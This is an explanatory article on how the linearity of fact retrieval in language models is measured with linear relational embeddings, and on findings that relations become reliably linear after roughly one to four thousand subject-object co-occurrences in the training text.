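# Co-occurrence thresholds for linear fact representations in language models

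## What does it mean for a model to store a fact linearly?

A language model is a neural network that learns facts as it learns to predict text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". Researchers call a relation such as country to capital *linear* in a given model when one simple operation, the same for every country, turns the model's internal representation of the country into the one from which it produces the capital. Some relations are not linear, including some on which the model answers correctly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked this difference to how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training text. In the three models they studied, a relation was reliably linear once they had appeared together roughly one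 to four thousand times on average.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Most of what a model learns about the world comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which it adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to better predict each next token in a very large body of text. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tokens from words, defining a token as a subword that a program called a tokeniser cuts out of the text. A common name may be a single token, while a rare surname may take several.

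The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo, one of the main models studied in this area, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains about four thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next.

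Researchers who test how a model handles facts usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as France, capital city, Paris. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the recall of a triple as two steps. First, the early layers add information about the subject to its hidden state. By about halfway through the computation, the state at the last token of "Miles Davis" contains the fact that he played the trumpet, as well as others such as his birthplace. Then the later layers pick out the fact that the prompt asks for and turn it into a word. The claim that a relation is linear concerns this second step.

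### One map for a whole relation

A linear map takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. In symbols, **o** ≈ *W***s** + *b*, where **s** is the subject's hidden state, **o** is the state that produces the object, and *W* and *b* belong to the relation and stay the same for all subjects. (Mathematicians call a map with an offset affine, but most of the literature says linear.)

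In an invented example, hidden states have only two numbers. The state for France is (2, 1) and the state for Japan is (1, 3). The rule swaps the two numbers, which is done by the matrix, and then adds 1 to the first, which is the offset. This takes France to (2, 2) and Japan to (4, 1). The rule works for both countries if the model produces "Paris" from the first result and "Tokyo" from the second. Italy was not used to find the rule. If the rule also takes Italy's state to one from which the model produces "Rome", then the countries and their capitals are arranged in matching ways, and a single rule covers all three pairs.

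A lookup table is the opposite arrangement, with a separate entry for each country. The entries for France and Japan don't help the model find Italy's capital. A model could still answer every question about capitals correctly this way, without any common rule linking countries to capitals.

A linear map needs to be tested on subjects that weren't used to fit it. A matrix for states of four thousand numbers has about 16 million entries, enough to map two dozen countries to any two dozen outputs, including the wrong capitals. A perfect fit on those countries is therefore not evidence that the model stores capitals linearly. Hernandez and colleagues derived each map from eight examples and tested it on other subjects. For capitals in the model GPT-J, the map gave the same first token as the full model in 84 to 87 percent of cases, depending on how they worded the prompt.

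The phrase "storing a fact linearly" is slightly loose, because it is the retrieval of the fact that is linear. When Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's vector before the early layers had enriched it, the results were much worse. Those early layers may well work more like a lookup, and earlier research they cite describes parts of the network as key-value stores. This is compatible with linear retrieval, since the early layers could add facts to the subject's vector one at a time and a shared linear map could still read them out.

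### From family trees to word vectors

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) proposed a system that learns a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation, so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gives approximately the vector of the related concept. They called this linear relational embedding, and researchers now use the same name for the maps they fit to language models.

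The first demonstration was arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round at ten. A person might solve it by placing the digits in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that adding 3 is a turn of 108 degrees, which takes 4 to 7. The system was trained on 70 of the 90 possible triples and completed all 90 correctly. It also arranged the digits in a circle, but in a different order. Adding 1 was a turn of 108 degrees backwards, so adding 3 was a turn of 324 degrees backwards, which is the same as 36 degrees forwards.

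The harder test was a pair of family trees, one English and one Italian, with 112 triples such as Colin, aunt, Jennifer. The system answered correctly even when Paccanaro and Hinton withheld 12 of the triples. In one case they removed both facts about Colin's aunts, and the system still found the two women from the rest of the tree, which a lookup table could not have done. Hinton's 1986 network typically made one or two errors with only four triples withheld. On a larger, real family tree, the new method's characteristic error was to treat "brother of" as "son of the parents of", so that a man came out as his own brother. A single matrix per relation has no obvious way to exclude the man himself.

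Paccanaro and Hinton built linearity into their system. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, later found something similar in the word vectors of a network trained only to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words in the same relation tended to differ by the same offset. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". This is the simplest sort of linear relation, in which the matrix is the identity and only the offset changes the vector.

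The pattern did not always hold. On 8,000 analogy questions about grammar, the best vectors from Mikolov and colleagues gave the correct answer almost 40 percent of the time, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent on questions about verb forms but only 24 percent on questions about adjectives.

Scores on later benchmarks were much higher, but Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that the most popular benchmark drew more than half of its questions about meaning from a single relation, capital to country. They built a more balanced test of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. A set of vectors that scored 80 percent on the popular benchmark scored under 29 percent on theirs. In a second family of vectors, accuracy on capitals reached 79 percent,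 while accuracy on animals and their shelters (fox to den) was zero at every setting they tried. They also remarked in passing that rare words by themselves lower performance, an early hint of the role of frequency, which theorists of word analogies later took up.

### The same unevenness in transformers

In these older systems, each word had one fixed vector. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a word's vector changes from layer to layer and depends on the surrounding text. The model also applies many non-linear operations to get from the subject to the answer, so there was no strong reason to expect that one matrix could approximate the whole computation.

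Hernandez and colleagues tested linear maps on 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, from capitals and musical instruments to the colours of fruit, and counted only facts that the model got right. In 48 percent of the relations, the fitted map reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. The results were much worse for the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they tested matched the model's answers more than 6 percent of the time. Every method had only a handful of examples to learn from, so they could have missed a linear map that takes more data to find. Still, the same number of examples was enough for many other relations.

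The pattern was not peculiar to GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations from most to least linear in three models and found that the rankings largely agreed. They expressed the agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 they agree perfectly, at 0 there is no such tendency, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. There are two common versions, and the research on this subject uses both:

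- **Pearson correlation** measures how close the data points lie to a straight line.
- **Spearman correlation** first replaces each value with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) and so measures only whether the two orderings agree.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ considerably when one of the quantities is a count of how often words appear. Take five imaginary relations whose subjects and objects appear together 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times, with linearity scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The orderings match, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only about 0.76, because the last count is much larger than the rest and the points don't fall on a straight line. Taking the logarithm of the counts makes each tenfold increase an equal step, which raises the Pearson correlation to 1. Neither correlation shows whether one quantity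 causes the other.

The Spearman correlation of the linearity scores was 0.85 between GPT-J and the older GPT-2-XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B. Different developers made these models, so this agreement suggests that much of the variation in linearity comes from the relations themselves, or from the text that all such models learn from, and less from chance differences in a single training run.

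This leaves open why some relations are linear and others are not. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst cases had names of people or companies as their answers, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for a linear code at a single layer. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Merullo and colleagues point to the relation between a star and its constellation, where a linear map worked for fewer than 30 percent of the entities, compared with more than 80 percent for a country and its largest city. Yet there are few possible answers, since astronomers recognise only 88 constellations. Most people seldom write about either the stars or the chief executives, and Merullo and colleagues tested whether that was the reason.

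### Why the test needs open training data

Testing for a co-occurrence threshold requires counting how often each subject and object appear together in the training text, which outsiders can't do for most models. Many developers release a model's weights (its trained parameters), which are enough to fit a linear map, but they rarely release the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) distinguishes these open-weights models, which provide only the end product of development, from fully open models, which come with their training data and code. Soldaini and colleagues list Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen among the strong open models at the time whose training data was undisclosed.

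A count for the finished model is also not quite enough, because capitals differ from constellations in many ways besides frequency, and any of these could be the real cause of a difference in how linearly the model stores them. Researchers can instead follow one relation through training as its examples accumulate, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved at known points. The whole model is improving at the same time, so it is more informative to compare relations that reach a given count early in training with relations that reach it late. This requires knowing which text the model had seen by each checkpoint.

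OLMo meets these conditions. The Allen Institute for AI built it for this kind of research. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released models with one and seven billion parameters, along with their code, training logs and hundreds of checkpoints. The models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, in batches of about four million tokens, and anyone can use the released files to reconstruct which sequences the models saw at each training step. Merullo and colleagues used updated versions of both sizes from later in 2024.

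The text is Dolma, an English-only corpus of about three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents. Web pages make up roughly four fifths of it. The rest is code, scientific papers, social media posts, public-domain books and encyclopaedic text. Encyclopaedic text makes up less than 0.2% of the version that Soldaini and colleagues describe. A count of how often France and Paris appear together in Dolma therefore comes mostly from ordinary web pages, many of which mention both without stating that Paris is the capital of France.

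The third model, *GPT-J*, is older. EleutherAI, an open research group, released it in 2021 with six billion parameters, which made it the largest public model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time. It was trained for 402 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as for the OLMo models, on the Pile, which *The Pile* (2021) describes as 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Merullo and colleagues did not have GPT-J's exact training batches, so they could count co-occurrences only over the whole corpus. GPT-J serves as a check on the finished OLMo models, since it comes from a different developer and was trained on different text, but the evidence on how linearity develops during training comes from OLMo alone.

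## How is the linearity of a relation measured?

Most of the evidence on co-occurrence thresholds depends on one procedure for fitting a linear map and two scores for evaluating the map. Hernandez and colleagues devised the procedure and both scores, and Merullo and colleagues adopted them with some changes.

### Deriving the map from the model

Hernandez and colleagues use the model's own computation to derive a linear map from subjects to objects, rather than training one on many examples. They treat part of the model as a function, **o** = *F*(**s**, *c*). Here **s** is the hidden state at the last token of the subject in some middle layer, *c* is the rest of the prompt (such as "plays the"), and **o** is the last-layer hidden state from which the model produces the first token of the object. *F* is everything the model computes between **s** and **o**, and it is highly non-linear.

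Close to any single point, however, a smooth function is almost linear. A first-order Taylor expansion uses this to estimate the output for a state **s** from the output for a nearby state **s**₀:

*F*(**s**, *c*) ≈ *F*(**s**₀, *c*) + *J*(**s** − **s**₀)

*J* is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries each give the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. Multiplying out the bracket gives a linear map with an offset, *J***s** + *b*, where *b* = *F*(**s**₀, *c*) − *J***s**₀.

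An expansion around Miles Davis describes the model's behaviour near Miles Davis, and the slopes could be quite different near Cat Stevens. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute the Jacobian and the offset at eight subjects and average them:

*W* = mean of *J*ᵢ  and  *b* = mean of [*F*(**s**ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ**s**ᵢ]

The result is the linear relational embedding (LRE) for the relation. Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument than with some other plausible word. If *F* were exactly linear, all eight Jacobians would be the same and the LRE would be perfect. When the Jacobians vary a lot between subjects, their average is a poor approximation for a new subject. Using exactly eight examples is not critical, since scores for most relations levelled off after about five, and eight was the most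 that fitted in the graphics card's memory.

### The scale and the anchor

The averaged slopes turn out to be too shallow. Hernandez and colleagues took pairs of subjects and compared the true change in the model's output between them with the change that *W* implies. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as large for countries and their capitals. They attribute the problem to layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors inside the model and so hides changes in their size. Their remedy is to multiply *W* by a constant, β:

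LRE(**s**) = β*W***s** + *b*

Each model has a single β. For GPT-J it is 2.25, which raises the average share of matching predictions from 43 percent (at β = 1) to 59 percent.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the formula in a way that makes the role of β easier to see. They also put β inside the offset, which gives:

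LRE(**s**) = mean of *F*(**s**ᵢ) + β × mean of *J*ᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ)

The first term is an anchor, the average output for the eight reference subjects, and it is the same whichever subject comes next. Only the second term depends on the subject. When the slopes are too shallow, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for everyone. A β above 1 gives the subject more weight. (In the original version β multiplies only *W***s**. For a given β, the outputs of the two versions differ by a vector that is the same for every subject.)

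Rohweder and colleagues also tested what the matrix and the offset each contribute, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The LRE for capitals produced the right capital for 12 of them. Combining its offset with the matrix from the LRE for largest cities also produced 12 capitals, while the offset alone produced none. The offset seems to mostly determine whether the map produces the capital or the largest city, while the matrix carries information about the country that is useful for both relations.

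How much the offset matters depends on the kind of relation. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped the offset and tested *W***s** on GPT-J, using Gladkova and colleagues' balanced set of word pairs. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, the matrix alone matched the model 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the full LRE. On the other relations, the figures were 40 and 61 percent. The best β for this data was 7, about three times the value Hernandez and colleagues chose for the same model, so β depends on the relations as well as the model.

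### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness, the simpler of the two scores, is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same first token, whether or not that token is correct.

A map could match the model's answers without resembling the way in which the model arrives at them. Causality addresses this by running the map backwards. Suppose the model associates Miles Davis with the trumpet (output **o**) and Cat Stevens with the guitar (output **o**′). If the LRE is a good description of the model, its inverse gives the change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should turn the answer into "guitar":

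Δ**s** = *W*⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**)

Hernandez and colleagues add Δ**s** to the subject's state and then run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction, and causality is the share of edits that succeed.

In practice, the exact inverse of *W* works badly. The singular values of *W* measure how strongly it passes on different directions in the subject's state, and some are close to zero. Inverting *W* reverses these strengths, so the directions that barely affect the object receive the largest changes. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, which keeps only the strongest directions. They choose how many to keep for each relation, from 17 to 243 for GPT-J. In the case they plot, keeping more than about 256 lowered causality, while faithfulness stayed level.

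They also checked that the edit does more than insert the answer at the subject's position. For a selection of relations, the edit's success rate varied across layers in much the same way as when they replaced Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's actual state. Inserting the output state for "guitar", or the model's vector for that word, gave different results.

Merullo and colleagues add a stricter variant, hard causality, which counts an edit as successful only if the chosen object becomes the top prediction. Hernandez and colleagues already define ordinary causality that way, so the ordinary score in the later paper is presumably more lenient. Perhaps it requires only that the new object overtake the old one, but Merullo and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper for the details. Their thresholds use the ordinary score, so a causality of 0.9 may not mean quite the same thing in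 the two papers.

### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and a musician plays either the trumpet or the guitar. In the output state, the first number is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar", and the model picks the instrument with the higher score.

The two reference musicians are a trumpeter, with state (1, 0) and output (7, 1), and a guitarist, with state (−1, 0) and output (3, 5). At both points the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), so *W* has the same rows. Raising the first number in a subject's state by 1 therefore raises the trumpet score by 1 and lowers the guitar score by 1, while the second number has almost no effect. The offset is (5, 3), the average of (7, 1) − (1, −1) = (6, 2) and (3, 5) − (−1, 1) = (4, 4). Because the two reference states average to zero, the offset is also the anchor.

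A new musician has the state (−0.8, 0). The model's output is (3.3, 4.5), so it answers "guitar". With β = 1, the LRE gives (−0.8, 0.8) + (5, 3) = (4.2, 3.8), so it wrongly answers "trumpet". The anchor puts the trumpet 2 points ahead, and the subject term offsets only 1.6 of them. The slopes in *W* are too shallow, since they imply that the trumpet score changes by 2 between the two reference musicians when it actually changes by 4. With β = 2, the LRE gives (−1.6, 1.6) + (5, 3) = (3.4, 4.6), which is "guitar" and therefore faithful.

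The causality test uses the trumpeter's output, (7, 1), as its target, so the output must change by (7, 1) − (3.3, 4.5) = (3.7, −3.5). The exact inverse of *W* gives Δ**s** = (3.6, 10). The 10 comes entirely from the weak direction, where a discrepancy of 0.2 in the outputs becomes a change of 10 in the input, and the edited state no longer resembles that of any musician. A rank-one pseudoinverse keeps only the strong direction and gives Δ**s** = (3.6, 0), which moves the state to (2.8, 0), well onto the trumpet side.

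This overshoots the real trumpeter's state, (1, 0). Dividing the edit by β would produce that state exactly, but Hernandez and colleagues found that edits in real models work better without the division, so β is not used in measuring causality.

### Results across 47 relations

The dataset has 26 factual relations, 8 about common sense, 6 about language and 7 about social bias, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues averaged each score over 24 random choices of the eight examples. A selection of the results for GPT-J shows how wide the spread is:

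| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
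| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The two scores rank relations similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but causality is higher than faithfulness in all but two of the 46 relations with results for GPT-J. Causality is above 0.9 for 24 relations, while faithfulness is above 0.9 for only 6. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that even an incomplete approximation can be good enough for an edit. This seems right, since the edit starts from two outputs that the model itself computed and only has to push the state far enough in roughly the right direction. A causality threshold of 0.9 is therefore much easier to reach than a faithfulness threshold of 0.9.

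Both scores depend on the layer. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness was high from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues think that later layers replace facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word. Their evidence is that the collapse disappeared when they removed the words between subject and object, so that the sport was the next word. Causality tends to fall earlier than faithfulness, possibly because other positions in the prompt already contain information about the original subject by then. The published scores for each relation come from the layer with the highest causality.

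### Changes for following a model through training

Merullo and colleagues wanted to compare the same relation across checkpoints and across models, and this led them to alter the procedure.

They fit a separate β for each relation because a single value could put some relations at a disadvantage. The choice of β affects only faithfulness. They choose the layer by causality, even where another layer would give higher faithfulness, so that each relation has one map for both measures.

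In a larger departure from Hernandez and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues include examples that the model gets wrong. Hernandez and colleagues had fitted each LRE only to facts that the model got right, but an early checkpoint gets few facts right, and the correct ones differ between checkpoints. Merullo and colleagues use the same eight examples throughout. To check whether incorrect examples affected the results, they fitted maps for OLMo-7B to examples that were all correct, half correct or all incorrect, and found no notable difference in either score. This is a little surprising, but one explanation is that the Jacobian reflects how the model handles the relation in general, which may be much the same whether or not it has learned a particular fact.

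They prefer causality to faithfulness because, at early checkpoints, a model may answer almost every prompt with the same token. A map that ignores the subject and always returns that token would then be almost perfectly faithful, even though the model has learned nothing about the relation. A high causality score is harder to get this way, because an edit has to change the model's answer from one object to another.

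### What can distort the scores

Both scores use only the first token of the object. This does little harm in most relations, because on average 93 percent of a relation's objects have a first token in GPT-J that no other object shares. But the names of the 962 mothers in the dataset have only 380 different first tokens, and many university names begin with "University".

Rohweder and colleagues examined the university relation in OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model in the OLMo family. The model answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would match it 59 percent of the time. They report the same faithfulness, 0.59, for the LRE, so this score is no evidence that the LRE distinguishes one person's university from another's. Shared first tokens do not always lead to high faithfulness, however. They are even more common among mothers' names, where faithfulness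 was 0.07.

The same rule produced a larger error with years. The LREs for presidents' birth years and election years at first had a faithfulness of 1.000. OLMo-3's tokeniser never joins a digit to the space before it, so the first token of every answer was a bare space, and the map matched the model by predicting that space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. If the 2 errors had stayed among their 28 relations, the main correlation in their paper, between faithfulness and a predictor that ignores the relation, would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. Hernandez and colleagues had found a related problem in LLaMA-13B, which splits years into digits, so that nearly every answer begins with "1". They left those relations out.

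When a name is ambiguous, the test may concern a different entity from the one in the dataset, which can lower a relation's score even if the model stores that sort of fact linearly. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo-3 associates with the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that work. The associations for the actor Barry Sobel fit a rabbi named Henry Sobel, and those for the star rho01 Cnc concerned computer-controlled machining. The last few tokens of a name seem to dominate the result. Ambiguous names probably affect co-occurrence counts too, since a search for a name also finds other people who share it.

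A small set of possible answers tends to inflate the scores. If the only answers are two genders, a map can be right half the time by luck, and an edit that just pushes the state away from one answer is likely to produce the other. A single very common answer also tends to inflate faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation between landmarks and continents from their analysis because 74 percent of its answers are Antarctica. How much the number of subjects per object explains differences in linearity is a question for the studies of later models.

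Some scores are also imprecise. The dataset has only 24 countries for the capital relation, and eight of them serve as examples, so each of the remaining 16 shifts the score by about 6 percentage points. Rohweder and colleagues add that they chose the layer and β on the same subjects that they scored, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

### Two other measures

Two papers from 2026 use linear probes instead of Jacobians. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a hidden state.

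Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, set a stricter standard than agreement on the top answer. They require a linear map from the subject's state to reproduce the model's whole probability distribution over a fixed list of answers. Their tasks involve sentences and not fact triples. In one, the model reads a sentence together with a question about its tense and assigns probabilities to "past", "present" and "future". The probe receives only the hidden state of the sentence, without the question. It has one set of weights and one offset per answer, and it learns to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities:

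KL = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

Here *p* is the model's distribution, *q* is the probe's, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "past" 98 percent and the other two tenses 1 percent each, while the probe gives them 60, 20 and 20 percent, both have the same top answer but the divergence is about 0.42.

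On tense, probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B both scored about 0.95 for agreement with the model's top answer (as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1). The two models are equally linear by this looser standard, which is close to faithfulness. They differ by the stricter standard, divergence, which was 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma.

Valer and colleagues also guard against the problem that Merullo and colleagues noticed in early checkpoints. They use a collapse score, which approaches 1 when a model gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the input. Gemma scored 0.91 when judging whether sentences were subjective, so a good fit on that task would mean very little.

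They ran LREs on the same tasks, and the LREs came close to the new probe only at judging whether sentences were true. They conclude that the LRE misses some linear structure. This is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. The probe learned from thousands of sentences and the LRE from five, and the LRE needed a different prompt, under which the models were sometimes strongly biased towards particular answers.

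Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, use real language models to test a prediction from a theory of how models store facts. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by comparing this vector with the final hidden state. Their probe maps the subject's state **s** directly to the output vector **d** of the correct answer's first token. Training minimises 1 − cos(*W***s** + *b*, **d**), so only the direction has to match and no scale like β is needed. A fact counts as linearly encoded if, for a subject outside the training set, the probe's output is closer in direction to the correct token's vector than to any other token's.

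Across five models, the probes at the best layer found the right token for 58 to 66 percent of facts about people and 33 to 46 percent of facts about films. These figures include facts that the models may not have learned, so some failures could be due to missing knowledge rather than non-linearity. On a separate benchmark, Ravfogel and colleagues kept only facts for which the right token was among the model's top three predictions. On these facts, the probes scored 53 to 55 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

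Ravfogel and colleagues describe their target as more demanding than that of the LRE, because the probe has to produce the answer's own vector, not just a state that leads to the answer. Their test is easier in another respect, because the probe learns from many correct answers per relation and can exploit any clue in the subject's state, whether or not the model uses it. A person's surname, for example, helps predict their native language. For facts about people, probes on the input vectors, before the first layer, achieved an average reciprocal rank of 0.44 (1 would mean that the right token always came first), compared with 0.69 at the best layer. Hernandez and colleagues had found that LREs do much worse on such vectors.

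A trained probe can therefore detect linear structure that the model doesn't use to answer, while an LRE fitted to eight examples can miss structure the model does use. Neither Valer and colleagues nor Ravfogel and colleagues edit the hidden states of these pretrained models to see whether the answers change, or compare their scores with co-occurrence counts. The published thresholds are for causality, as Merullo and colleagues measure it.

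## How often must subject and object co-occur before a relation is linear?

Merullo and colleagues took 25 factual relations, with 10,488 different subjects and objects, from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. They dropped the relation about landmarks and continents, leaving 24. For each relation, they compared the causality of its LRE with the average co-occurrence count of its subject-object pairs. They did this once for GPT-J and at eight checkpoints for each OLMo model, ranging from 41 billion to about 2 trillion training tokens.

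### Counting pairs in two trillion tokens

Merullo and colleagues counted the passages in the training text that contain both a fact's subject and its object, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet". In their illustration, this pair has a count of 2,128. They used this count as a substitute for how often the text states the fact itself, that Miles Davis played the trumpet, which is harder to count because writers can state it in many ways.

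The study cites *T-REx* (2018), a dataset that matches facts from a knowledge base to text, as evidence that co-occurrence is a good proxy for a stated fact. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), T-REx covers 11 million facts and 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, and its three matching methods were 98, 96 and 88 percent accurate on a test set. But a Wikipedia abstract is a short introduction to one topic, so if the abstract on Miles Davis mentions the trumpet, it very probably states that he played it. The OLMo versions in the study learned mostly from ordinary web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. A passage of that length can easily mention both Davis and the trumpet for some other reason, for example in a list of jazz records for sale.

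The proxy is therefore probably less accurate for OLMo's training text than for Wikipedia. This wouldn't matter much for comparing relations if about the same share of co-occurrences stated the fact in each relation. It matters more for anyone who reads a threshold as the number of times the text must state a fact. If only one co-occurrence in ten states the fact, 2,000 co-occurrences amount to 200 statements.

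The counts for OLMo are exact. Merullo and colleagues wrote a program that goes through the training batches in their original order and records every appearance of the roughly 10,000 terms. A pair counts as co-occurring when both terms appear in the same sequence. Searching about two trillion tokens took around a day on 900 processors. Counting by sequence reflects how the model learns, because training often splits a long document into several sequences. If "Miles Davis" is in one sequence and "trumpet" is in another, the model can't use the first to predict the second.

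For GPT-J, they counted co-occurrences in whole documents in the Pile, using an existing search tool, What's in My Big Data. To see how much the choice of method matters, they applied both counting methods to the finished OLMo-7B. The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94. Whole-document counts were generally somewhat higher because many documents are longer than a sequence.

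Merullo and colleagues describe the two sets of counts as extremely close. But their plot seems to use logarithmic axes, so a slope of 0.94 means that the percentage difference between the counts varies with their size rather than staying at 6 percent. If the line passes through the origin, a whole-document count of 1,000 corresponds to about 660 sequences, and a count of one million corresponds to about 440,000. These gaps are small compared with the range of the counts, but large enough to shift a threshold noticeably.

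### The correlation with causality

In OLMo-7B, the Pearson correlation between co-occurrence count and causality was 0.82. It was presumably computed with the logarithm of the count, since the plots use the logarithm.

Appearing together seems to matter more than either name being common. Merullo and colleagues also counted subjects and objects separately, to test whether models handle common names better whether or not they appear together. The correlation with causality was 0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects, both notably lower than the 0.82 for co-occurrence. (Their sentence giving the separate correlations mentions both OLMo models, and it is not entirely clear whether each figure applies to both.)

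The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that frequency and linearity are related. With 24 independent data points, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.92, while the interval for 0.66 runs from about 0.35 to 0.84. Including several checkpoints doesn't increase the number of relations. The three counts also overlap, because a pair can appear together often only if both its members are common. Merullo and colleagues did not separate the counts in a single regression. Rohweder and colleagues found a different ranking in OLMo 3, where object counts had the highest correlation.

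### Three thresholds

Merullo and colleagues treat a causality above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. For each model, they report the co-occurrence count above which average causality exceeds that level:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens at last checkpoint | Co-occurrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 2 trillion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 2 trillion | 4,447 |

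In the abstract of the same paper, including the version on the conference's website, Merullo and colleagues reverse the first two, writing that linear representations form in OLMo-7B and GPT-J at 1,000 and 2,000 co-occurrences "respectively". The table is more likely to be right, since it has the exact values and the plots next to it have the same numbers in the same order. An earlier workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives a range of one to two thousand for the two larger models together. The mix-up probably happened when the range became two figures.

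The four-digit thresholds look more precise than they are. They equal *e* to the power of 7.0, 7.6 and 8.4, so Merullo and colleagues seem to have placed the cuts at round values on a natural-log axis. Moving GPT-J's cut from 7.0 to 6.9 or 7.1 would change its threshold to 992 or 1,212. The three thresholds are better described as about a thousand, about two thousand and a bit over four thousand.

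### What the thresholds measure

Merullo and colleagues chose each threshold so that relations with subject-object co-occurrence counts above it are highly linear on average. Linearity tends to rise with co-occurrence, and the threshold does not mark a count at which relations suddenly become linear.

Take an invented model with seven relations:

| Relation | Average co-occurrence count | Causality |
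|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.40 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 |
| C | 900 | 0.95 |
| D | 1,500 | 0.80 |
| E | 8,000 | 0.93 |
| F | 60,000 | 0.98 |
| G | 200,000 | 1.00 |

The average causality of relations C to G is 0.93. Including B lowers it to 0.88, so the threshold is between 300 and 900. Relation D is above the threshold, even though its own causality is only 0.80. If the researchers added two more very common relations, each with a causality of 1.00, the average from B upwards would rise to 0.91 and the threshold would drop below 300, although nothing about the model or the original seven relations would have changed.

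A real threshold depends in the same way on which relations are in the dataset. It also depends on the 0.9 cutoff, for which Merullo and colleagues give no particular reason. The thresholds would have been lower with a cutoff of 0.8 and higher with 0.95.

The way they tuned the LREs may also have some effect. They picked the layer for each relation by its causality and tried about a hundred ranks for the pseudoinverse. Taking the best of many noisy scores tends to give a slightly inflated result, unless the final score comes from different subjects. The effect is largest for relations with few subjects, such as several about countries. These relations are also among those with the highest causality, so some of the scores just above 0.9 may be slightly too high.

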